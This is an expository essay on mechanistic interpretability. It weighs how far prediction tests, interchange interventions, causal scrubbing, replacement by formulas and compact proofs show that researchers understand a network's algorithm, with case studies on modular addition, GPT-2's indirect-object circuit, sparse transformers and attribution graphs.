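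Language models gained far more from such explanations in Hong and Roth's tests, about 15 points for a stronger predictor and 30 for a weaker one. The models could decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often. Their predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. A language model's score is therefore a poor substitute for a score from people, at least on these questions.

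### A perfect copy and an endless account

Better controls can't fix two deeper problems. Suppose someone copies all of a network's weights to a second computer. The copy predicts the network's output on every input, including every altered input, so it scores perfectly on both forms of the test. Yet the person who made the copy has learned nothing about how the network works.

Limiting the test to people wouldn't rule out imitation, because people can also learn to imitate a model, as the workers did when they learned a photograph model's habits from feedback alone. Researchers also already use near-copies as predictors. Sun trains a second model of the same design to reproduce the first one's outputs, with and without highlighted words in its input, and uses the difference to estimate how useful the highlights would be to people. Sun also gives the predictor highlights for the test inputs,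 which *ConSim* rules out because of the risk of leaks.

In a purer case of imitation, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change its own behaviour. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 examples about Qwen. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and both matched or came close to Claude Opus 4.8. Neither model had to give reasons for its predictions. Learning to predict behaviour also proved easier than learning to explain it, since the same kind of investigation had produced the explanations that misled strong predictors.

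Someone who passes the prediction test by discovering that a network returns the larger of two numbers has gained real insight into which function the network computes, but may not know the steps it follows.

The opposite problem is an account that is true but too long to use. A language model with 8 billion weights needs roughly 8 billion multiplications to produce one word fragment. At one multiplication per second, a person would need about 250 years. An algorithm-level account should be much shorter, because it would replace long stretches of arithmetic with meaningful steps, but it may still be too long. A model that has learned thousands of facts, spelling rules and exceptions may have no short description. A researcher could understand any page of a correct account and explain how the parts fit together, but still be unable to predict the next output by hand.

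An account of the model can be turned into a program and run on a computer, as people do with tree search, so that the test doesn't depend on a reader's stamina. If the program's outputs differ from the model's, the account is wrong or incomplete. Even if they match, the program could still use different steps from the model's, and ruling that out takes tests that intervene inside the model.

### What passing and failing establish

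Algorithm-level understanding therefore doesn't require passing the test, if passing means that a person predicts correctly in an experiment, within minutes and from memory. It requires passing only in the weaker sense that a complete account must give the right outputs when someone or something carries it out without error. Passing in either sense isn't sufficient, because different algorithms can produce the same outputs. A good score is evidence that the predictor knows part of the model's input-output function, for inputs like those in the test. Only the improvement over a suitable control is evidence about the explanation.

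A failed prediction is more informative when poor memory or arithmetic can't explain it. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, although the top-ranked word was in GPT-5-mini's prompt and required no calculation, it barely helped the model. Maps of foxes didn't help crowdworkers, even though the workers could look back at them, while others succeeded with maps of huskies under the same conditions.

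Failing the prediction test shows that the person predicting didn't get a usable description of what the model does on new inputs, either from the scores or from anything else available. The scores may still be accurate. For importance maps, length rarely explains the failure, because most maps take only seconds to read. If a map did contain the model's procedure, people should be able to use it at least on simple inputs.

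## What would a stronger standard require?

An account of a network's algorithm should pass tests that don't depend on a reader's memory or arithmetic. Researchers haven't agreed on a single standard, but the tests they use amount to five demands, listed here roughly from the easiest to the hardest:

1. The account names the intermediate quantities and the steps that connect them. The test is to look for those quantities among the network's internal values.
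2. It predicts what the network will output after someone changes an internal value. The test is to make the change and run the rest of the network.
3. It predicts behaviour on kinds of input that nobody used to form it. The test is to run the network on them.
4. It can stand in for part of the network. The test is to replace that part with a written program, or with weights set by hand, and see whether the behaviour stays the same.
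5. It supports a proof of how well the network performs. The proof must take less work than trying every input.

Addition modulo a prime number is a good test case because researchers have explained how a model does it in enough detail to check the explanation against each requirement.

### Adding numbers on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them. It memorised those first and started to get the other pairs right only after thousands more passes through the data. Nanda and colleagues then worked out the finished network's algorithm from its weights and internal values.

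With modulus 7, the algorithm adds 3 and 5 as follows. Let w = 2π/7, which is a seventh of a full turn.

1. Place both numbers on a circle. The number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), so 3 becomes (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97).
2. Add the two angles by multiplying coordinates:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
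   The result is (0.62, 0.78). Eight steps around a circle of seven end one step past the start, so this is the point for 1.
3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is the right answer and falls as c gets further from it on the circle.
4. Output the answer with the highest score.

Here c = 1 scores 1 and c = 2 scores 0.62. That lead of 0.38 would shrink to 0.0015 with modulus 113, so the network repeats the calculation on several circles and adds up the scores. Each circle has its own frequency, which is the number of steps between neighbouring numbers. The table shows the scores for 3 + 5 with frequencies 1 and 2.

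| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

An answer that comes close on one circle does badly on the other, and the lead grows to 1.60. The network Nanda and colleagues studied uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

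The quantities in this account appear inside the network. Its final weights project the activations of the preceding layer's 512 neurons onto ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. Along those directions, the formulas for cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) account for 93% to 98% of the variation across inputs. A weighted sum of the five scoring terms accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's final scores.

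An importance map of the input (3, 5) would show that both numbers matter. An influence list would rank the training pairs by how much each one affected the score for 1. Both could be perfectly accurate without identifying a circle, an angle or a multiplication in the model's computation.

Finding a quantity inside a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. In the network for modulus 113, for example, the first representation of the numbers contains a sixth frequency that later parts of the network hardly use.

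### Swapping in the sum from another input

Researchers can test whether the network uses a quantity by changing it. If an account locates the sum a + b at a certain place in the network, they can run the network on (2, 2) and record the values there. They then run it on (3, 5), overwrite that place with the recorded values, and let the rest of the network run. If the account is right, the output should change from 1 to 4. If they swap in only the representation of the second number, the output should be 3 + 2 = 5.

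This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the account predicts. With modulus 7 there are 49 inputs, and so 2,401 ordered pairs to swap between. If the prediction is right for 2,300 of them, the accuracy is about 96%. With modulus 113 there are 163 million pairs, so one would test a sample. *PLOT* (2026), a method for locating such quantities in a network, still uses this measure, calculated over the pairs tested.

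If every swap works as predicted, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description whose intermediate quantities respond to changes the same way the network's do. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the general theory.

A network can give all the right answers and still not match the proposed algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that is correct on all four of its possible inputs but matches the algorithm on only 26 of 32 swaps, or 81.25%. A low score can also mean that researchers tested the wrong match between algorithm and network, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that they may then miss a structure that is really there.

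A quantity is hard to locate because a network seldom stores it in a single neuron. In the network for modulus 113, the computation for frequency 14 is spread across 44 neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) deals with this by rotating a layer's values onto new axes, swapping the values along some of those axes, and rotating back.

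The choice of swaps matters too, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory doesn't specify which ones to test. Swapping the whole sum is a rather weak test, because if a network looked up answers in a memorised table, swapping in its answer for (2, 2) would also change the output from 1 to 4.

A swap on one circle is more informative. Suppose a network uses the two frequencies in the table above, and we swap in the sum from (2, 2) for frequency 1 only. The account then predicts a score of 1.62 for c = 4, 1.25 for c = 5 and 0.10 for c = 1. A lookup table would give no reason to expect 5 in second place.

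If an importance map shows that both numbers matter, we can predict that changing either one will probably change the output, but not what the new output will be. An influence list can't be used to predict the effect of a swap, because it covers changes to the training data.

### Replacing whatever shouldn't matter

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a model by replacing internal values in ways that should not change the output if the explanation is correct. If an internal value depends only on the sum of the inputs modulo 7, its value on (3, 5) should be interchangeable with its value on (4, 4), (0, 1) or (6, 2), which all sum to 1 modulo 7. If a component is irrelevant according to the explanation, its value should be replaceable with its value on any random input.

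Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 forum post, describes an algorithm that makes all these replacements at once, working back from the output to the input. The algorithm then measures how much of the network's performance remains. A result of 100% means the network does as well as before, and 0% means it does no better than it would if the right answers were shuffled.

The method exposed gaps in accounts that had seemed sound. Induction heads are components that continue repeated sequences. In a two-layer network, the simplest account of them recovered only 35% of performance. Redwood Research raised this to 86% by adding details to the account, such as matching three consecutive word fragments instead of one. For a network that checks whether parentheses balance, accounts recovered between 72% and 88%, and the most specific account recovered the least. A researcher who later tried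 the method on modular addition reported in the comments that the account of that task held up quite well.

Scrubbing checks which inputs share an internal value, but not how the network encodes that value. An account in which the network stores the sum as a plain number from 0 to 6 would get the same result as one in which it stores the sum as an angle. The method also can't separate two features that always occur together in the data, and it can pass an account that leaves out a component whose only effect is to make the network perform worse. In later comments, one of the post's authors, speaking personally, defended the measure as the most reasonable one available but admitted being confused about how to interpret the percentages.

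### Predicting which additions are hard

The network for modulus 113 correctly answers pairs it never trained on, and the account predicts those answers. But those pairs are the same kind of input as the training pairs. A correct prediction is more impressive in a situation unlike the ones that suggested the account.

Nanda and colleagues applied their account to copies of the network saved during training. For each copy, they kept only the parts of its scores that belong to the five frequencies and measured how well those parts performed alone. That performance began to improve after about 1,400 passes through the data, while the full network's performance on new pairs stayed poor until about 9,400. The circular algorithm was therefore forming long before anyone could have noticed it from the outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that researchers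 have demonstrated such measures most completely in this setting. Influence scores also concern training, but they estimate which examples mattered and don't identify the algorithm that was forming.

In another case, two networks learned to do the same task in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two slightly different transformers on addition modulo 59. One was a standard transformer and learned the algorithm described above, which the researchers call the Clock. The other had its attention weights fixed so that both numbers always counted equally, and it learned a procedure they call the Pizza.

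The Pizza also begins by placing the numbers on a circle, but then it takes the midpoint between them. With modulus 7, the midpoint of 3 and 5 is (−0.56, −0.27), in the direction of the number 4. Doubling that angle gives eight steps, which is again the direction of 1. The midpoint is closer to the centre when the two numbers are further apart, and this makes all the scores smaller:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

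Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

| Pair (all add up to 1) | Clock score for c = 1 | Pizza score for c = 1 | Pizza's lead over the next answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| 3 and 5 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| 6 and 2 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

If two numbers are opposite each other, as 1 and 7 are on a clock face, their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The Pizza account, unlike the Clock account, therefore predicts errors on pairs with certain differences. Zhong and colleagues tested this by limiting each network to a single circle. The Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the numbers and was 32.8% overall, while the Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. With three circles, which fail on different pairs, the Pizza network reached 91.4% and the Clock network 100%. On single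 circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

Zhong and colleagues used gradients, the simplest importance score, as one way to tell the networks apart. The Pizza uses only the midpoint of the points for a and b, so the same small change to either point has exactly the same effect. The Clock multiplies coordinates, so the effect of changing one point depends on where the other is. The gradients for the two points had an average similarity of 99% in the Pizza network and 33% in the Clock network.

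This success with gradients depended on three conditions. First, Zhong and colleagues had two written algorithms, so they could work out what the gradients should look like. Second, they took a separate gradient for each coordinate of the network's first internal representation, whereas an ordinary map gives one score per number. Third, the two networks give the same answers but compute slightly different scores behind them, so gradients could reveal the difference.

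Influence lists would have been less help. Both networks learned the same task from the same data, so no one could tell from the data which algorithm a network uses. The two networks might have different influence scores, but it is hard to see how anyone could infer from a ranking of sums such as 2 + 6 = 1 that a network computes a midpoint or a multiplication.

### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Several numbers fit each condition, but only 10 fits both.

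A prime modulus has no factors to divide by, but the circles narrow down the answer in a similar way. In the table of scores for 3 + 5, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2, and frequency 2 to 1, 4 and 5, so only 1 gets a positive score from both. This argument holds whether the network found the angle by multiplying coordinates or by doubling the angle of a midpoint. The paper compares this to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of connections, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the waiting items in a list or a queue.

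The shared account predicts that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus. The experiments confirmed this for Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention, with both prime and composite moduli.

The Clock and the Pizza are also less distinct than their formulas suggest. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues found in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) that Pizza networks use additional frequencies, twice as high as the main ones. These make up for the weak scores on nearly opposite pairs and bring the networks' final scores closer to the Clock formula.

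Both sides can be right, because their descriptions predict different things. The shared algorithm predicts how many circles a network will use, while the choice between Clock and Pizza predicts which additions it will handle poorly. Anyone who claims to know a network's algorithm should therefore specify the claim's level of detail and test it at that level.

### Formulas in place of neurons

Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of the 512 neurons in their network closely follow short formulas made of sines and cosines of a single frequency. When they replaced those neurons' values with the formulas, the network's accuracy didn't change and its loss rose by only 3%. When they replaced the network's final scores with a weighted sum of the five scoring terms, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Deleting the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while deleting all the others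 slightly improved its performance.

If a replacement built from the account does better than the original network, the account is missing something. The network evidently contains leftovers, perhaps from the period when it was memorising, that slightly harm its performance. Someone who wants to know why a network makes mistakes needs an account that reproduces those mistakes. Checking this requires comparing outputs input by input, not just average performance.

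Some importance and influence methods also produce a runnable formula. LIME produces a weighted sum, but it approximates the model only near one input. Yeh and colleagues derived a sum over training examples that is accurate for every input, but calculating it requires running nearly the whole network.

The neuron formulas had a gap of their own. They describe the values that the neurons take, but not how the layer as a whole turns two points on a circle into the point for their sum. Yip and colleagues filled this gap for Pizza networks. Each neuron has its own angle φ on the input side, and almost exactly 2φ on the output side. For each frequency, adding up the neurons' contributions approximates an integral:

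∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full circle of angles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, and the total area of the rectangles is the score for c. This estimate is close even with few rectangles. With modulus 7 and five evenly spaced angles, the total for 3 + 5 is 0.667 for c = 1 and 0.402 for c = 2, while the exact values are 0.667 and 0.416.

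### Proving how well a network performs

Running a network on every possible input proves its accuracy, but this requires no understanding of how the network works, and most networks have far too many possible inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) therefore judge an explanation of a network by how short a proof it makes possible and how much that proof guarantees.

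"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. In its account, a network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller number, then copies the number that gets the most attention. The paper uses this account to construct computer-assisted proofs that a network's accuracy is at least a certain value. Wherever the account leaves something unexplained, the proof has to assume the worst case.

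| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the network into three pathways and check each one exhaustively | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of what the pathways do | 2 million | 70.2% |

More understanding made shorter proofs possible, but the shorter proofs guaranteed less. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was stronger for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

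The main obstacle is noise, the many small values in a trained network that no account explains. They nearly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for them all adding up in the same harmful direction, and this worst case grows quickly from one component to the next. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. A weak guarantee may therefore mean that the account is wrong, or only that nobody can rule out an unlikely worst case.

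Yip and colleagues used the same approach on modular addition. Their integral let them prove a bound on the error of the neurons' sum without running the network on every pair of inputs, which was not possible with the earlier accounts.

Among importance scores, the gradient comes closest to this standard. With a known limit on how quickly the gradient can change, it gives a guarantee about the output, but only near the input it explains. An influence list can't support a guarantee about a fixed network, because it estimates how the output would differ in networks trained on other data.

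### Many accounts of one small network

Several accounts of a model may pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two inner layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively.

One study found 85 circuits in a neural network that could each compute XOR without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit had 536 valid interpretations as a combination of logic gates such as AND and OR, or about 45,500 in total. The study also started from two different algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that might hold their intermediate quantities. Both algorithms passed every interchange intervention, and there were 159 ways to match them to the neurons.

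As the inner layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

These counts come from XOR, a very simple task with only four possible inputs. Every intermediate quantity is either 0 or 1, so there are few ways to detect a wrong account. The counts fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates. But they also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They think anyone who believes the problem disappears in large networks has to show why.

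Someone who claims to know which steps a network performs has to choose between incompatible accounts of them, because at most one can be right. An engineer who wants to predict or control the network could do without a unique account. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and they see no need to choose between them.

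Another reply is to make the tests stricter. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an account to cover all of a network's internal values and to give a causal justification for anything it leaves out. They doubt that preferring the simplest account would be enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more neuron. They also recommend judging accounts by several criteria together. Their searches applied the criteria for circuits and for interchange interventions separately, so we don't know how many of the 45,702 candidates would meet both sets, let alone all five demands.

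### When the translation does the work

Every test of an internal quantity depends on a map, a rule for translating the network's internal values into the quantities in the account. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map's complexity is unlimited, almost any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves that task, and passes every interchange intervention. The main conditions are that each layer takes different values for different inputs, and that every output can be produced by some setting of each layer.

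Modular addition shows why a stronger standard needs to limit how complicated the map between a network's internal values and a proposed algorithm's variables can be. Suppose someone proposes that a network adds a and b modulo 7 by first computing a − b and then adding 2b. For 3 and 5, this gives −2 + 10 = 8, which is 1 modulo 7, the right answer. If we replace a − b with its value from (2, 2), which is 0, the proposal predicts 0 + 10 = 10, which is 3 modulo 7. A complicated enough map can identify the input pair from the layer's values, calculate a − b itself, and after the swap choose internal values that make the network output 3. The proposal then passes the test even if the network never subtracts anything.

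Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used a task in which a model reads about two people and must name the one who receives something. If the text introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", the right continuation is "Juana". They trained flexible maps to match language models with random weights, which can't do this task, to a simple algorithm for it. Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%.

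The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate a layer's values but not do further calculations with them. In the same experiments, the success of linear maps followed the models' own performance during training much more closely. But networks may store some quantities in ways that a linear map can't read, and then a correct account would fail. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be, and recommend deciding case by case.

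It also helps to require correct predictions on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible map, it had low accuracy on names that weren't in its training data. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. Another useful check is to try the same kind of map on an untrained network, since any success there must come from the map.

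This objection applies much less to the account of modular addition. Its map consists of ten fixed directions, and the network's values along them follow sines and cosines of the sum, so the map itself could be doing very little of the addition.

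## Has any account of a neural network met the stronger standard?

The account of modular addition comes close to meeting all five demands, but it describes a one-layer network that performs only that task. No account of a language model has met them all. Researchers have explained particular behaviours of language models, but the explanations tend to be less complete for larger models.

### Indirect objects in GPT-2

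The best-known example is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Kevin Wang and colleagues. They studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with about 124 million weights, gives "Mary" a higher score than "John" in over 99% of such sentences.

Their account is about attention heads, the components that move information from one word's position to another. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and the circuit uses 26 of them in three main steps:

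1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
2. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. The last group attends to the name that is left and copies it to the output.

Wang and colleagues found these steps by replacing the outputs of individual heads with their outputs on other sentences. They then tested the whole circuit by measuring how far the right name's score exceeded the wrong name's. The difference averaged 3.56 in the full model and 3.10, or 87% as much, when they replaced the outputs of all the heads outside the circuit with average values.

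The circuit is more complicated than the three steps. Some heads lower the model's score for the right answer. Others start copying the right name only after researchers disable the heads that normally do it, so deleting one of these backups alone changes very little. Occlusion has the same problem when the input contains redundant words.

The account also predicts a weakness. If GPT-2 selects the name that isn't repeated, repeating both names should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the share of prompts on which GPT-2 gave the wrong name the higher probability rose from under 1% to about 23%. Errors increased as predicted, but if the three steps were a complete description, GPT-2 would have favored neither name and been wrong about half the time.

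Jatin Nainani and colleagues studied prompts like these in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The circuit still worked where the three-step algorithm should fail, using the same heads and a few extra connections. Wang and colleagues had therefore found the right components, but their short description of what the components compute was incomplete.

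The 87% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) applied standard circuit-finding methods to a mixture of two tasks that a model handles in different ways. The methods returned one circuit that combined both mechanisms and preserved the model's behaviour about as well as separate circuits did. A circuit can therefore do well on this measure even if it combines more than one algorithm.

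### Networks trained to be readable

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. To find the circuit for a task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while it could still do the task. When sparse and ordinary transformers predicted text equally well, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller.

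One circuit, which closes quotation marks, has an algorithm-level account that is short enough to remember. In Python code, quoted text must end with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. In an early layer, one neuron responds to any quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's value to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark.

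Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over the preceding text, then checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. The average falls as the text gets longer, even if the nesting stays the same. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to make mistakes on long lists, and it did.

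Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their results on using sparse models to explain ordinary ones are only preliminary. For now, the method is mostly useful to someone willing to train a new, much weaker model.

### Importance scores for internal parts

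Testing every component of a large network by swapping its value would take a separate run for each one. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. If u is an internal value and u′ is its value on another input, then

change in output ≈ (u′ − u) × ∂f/∂u

This is the gradient importance score multiplied by the size of the change, applied to an internal value instead of a word or pixel. One backward pass gives the gradient for every internal value. A variant called Edge Attribution Patching scores the connections between components. Researchers have used it to find circuits for tasks such as identifying indirect objects and comparing numbers, according to *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

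Gradients with respect to internal values can distinguish procedures that input scores can't. For the inputs a = 7 and b = 4, the two toy networks that return the larger input have the same input gradients, 1 for a and 0 for b. Both also contain the unit max(0, a − b), which equals 3. The first network adds this unit to b, so setting the unit to 0 lowers the output by 3. The second adds half the unit to the midpoint of a and b, so the same change lowers the output by 1.5. Attribution patching uses gradients to get exactly these numbers.

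We still can't tell from a score of 3 that the unit holds the difference between a and b. To learn that, we have to record the unit's value on many inputs or study the weights that lead into it. Gradients also miss the effect of an internal value where the output has levelled off, as they do for inputs.

To turn internal importance scores into an algorithm-level account, researchers therefore need to describe what each part represents and how the parts combine, and check the estimates with real interventions. Connections matter because a part can be active without much affecting what comes next. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that a feature's connections to later parts of a model predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour.

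### Attribution graphs

Anthropic combined these ingredients in two papers from 2025, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe attribution graphs as using gradient attributions to estimate how features affect a particular completion. Making one takes five steps:

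1. Train a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers that works with features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature represents one concept.
2. Run the substitute on a single prompt, adding an error term wherever its values differ from the original model's.
3. Hold the attention weights fixed at their values for that prompt, so that the direct effect of one feature on another is linear and easy to calculate.
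4. Remove the weak connections, then group and label similar features by hand.
5. Test the resulting graph by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". An importance map of this prompt could highlight "capital" and "Dallas", but it couldn't show Texas, because the prompt didn't mention it.

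On another prompt, Claude added 36 and 59 along two paths. One estimated the sum, while the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of carrying the one.

Anthropic's researchers reported that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a good graph explains the model's behavior on only one prompt. Because the method treats the attention weights as fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

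Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a behavior that had already been explained. In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a plausible year. They found that certain neurons lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise the scores of later ones.

Goodfire, a company that does interpretability research, trained a substitute for GPT-2 with 589,824 features, picked out the most influential ones for the 1711 prompt, and checked how each behaved across about 100 starting years. Several features did favour later years, but others were odd:

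- The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the war began in 90.
- One feature affected the output only when the starting year was 11.
- One favoured even numbers when the starting year was odd.
- One favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

Goodfire counts this as a successful replication because the graph identified relevant features without the original study's laborious experiments. It also acknowledges that the result is less clean and that some of the features look like lookups for special cases. Choosing features with a single prompt may have included irrelevant ones. The substitute may also divide up the computation differently from GPT-2, since its token accuracy was only 59%. If nobody had studied the mechanism before, researchers would have had no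 earlier answer to compare with the graph.

EleutherAI's *generating text using nl to simulate activations* considers a more demanding replacement, in which a language model would estimate how active each feature should be from a written description of it, and those estimates would go back into the original model. If this worked, one could eventually rewrite a whole model in terms of readable features and operations. One obstacle is that the features don't perfectly reproduce the model's internal values, even before anyone replaces them with descriptions.

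The table scores each account against the five demands.

| Demand | Modular addition | Indirect objects in GPT-2 | Sparse-weight transformers | Attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the quantities and steps | Yes | Mostly, for one type of sentence | Yes, for simple coding tasks | For about a quarter of prompts |
| Predicts the effect of internal changes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Often, where there is a good graph |
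| Predicts behaviour on new kinds of input | Yes | Partly | Yes, for some mistakes | Little evidence, since each graph covers one prompt |
| Can replace part of the network | Yes, for most neurons | No, the circuit still runs on GPT-2's weights | No, the circuit still runs on the model's weights | Partly, with an error term to fill the gaps |
| Supports a proof about performance | Partly | No | No | No |

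### Predicting when a model will be right

Even a partial account of a mechanism can help predict how well a model will do on unfamiliar inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five tasks, including identifying indirect objects. They altered the prompts in ways that shouldn't matter but made the model less accurate, such as adding typos or changing the language of the names, and then tried to predict which of the model's answers would be right.

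Their best method checks whether the model is still computing the quantity that the known mechanism needs. For indirect objects, that quantity is whether the answer is the first name or the second. Suppose the model answers a new prompt with the second name. The method takes the internal value that should encode "second" and inserts it into older prompts that the model answered correctly. If the model now gives the second name in those prompts too, its answer to the new prompt is probably right.

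The table compares this method with the model's own confidence and a probe. The probe is a simple classifier trained to predict whether the answer is correct, using the model's internal values at the last word of the prompt. Each number is the chance that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Task and alteration | Known mechanism | Model's confidence | Probe |
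|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, names from another language | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Judging whether a price is in a range, new currency | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions, distracting text added | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
| Following an instruction, prompt reworded | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 |

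The confidence column reports the best of four ways to calculate confidence, and the known-mechanism scores likewise come from the better of two versions of that method. The known-mechanism method scored highest on eight of the ten alterations, but its advantage was much smaller or absent on familiar prompts. For price ranges, the probe scored 0.955 on familiar prompts, compared with 0.907 for the known-mechanism method, but the probe's score fell sharply when the currency changed. The probe had evidently learned signals that happened to accompany right answers in the original prompts.

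The advantage was also smaller where researchers knew less about the mechanism. Exam questions on law and algebra, for example, share little except the multiple-choice format. On familiar exam questions, the model's confidence was a slightly better guide, scoring 0.810 against 0.785.

These are good results for mechanisms, but the task is easier than forecasting behaviour, because the method has to run the model on the new prompt and estimates only whether the answer is right, not what the answer will be. Some internal values in early layers had large causal effects on the output but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it goes on to get the answer right.

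*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) extends the idea from single answers to skills. A model may solve arithmetic problems in one format and fail when the same problems appear in another, so correct answers in the first format are weak evidence about the second. According to the paper, whether the model uses the same circuits for both formats helps predict whether its ability will carry over.

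### Is full reverse engineering a sensible goal?

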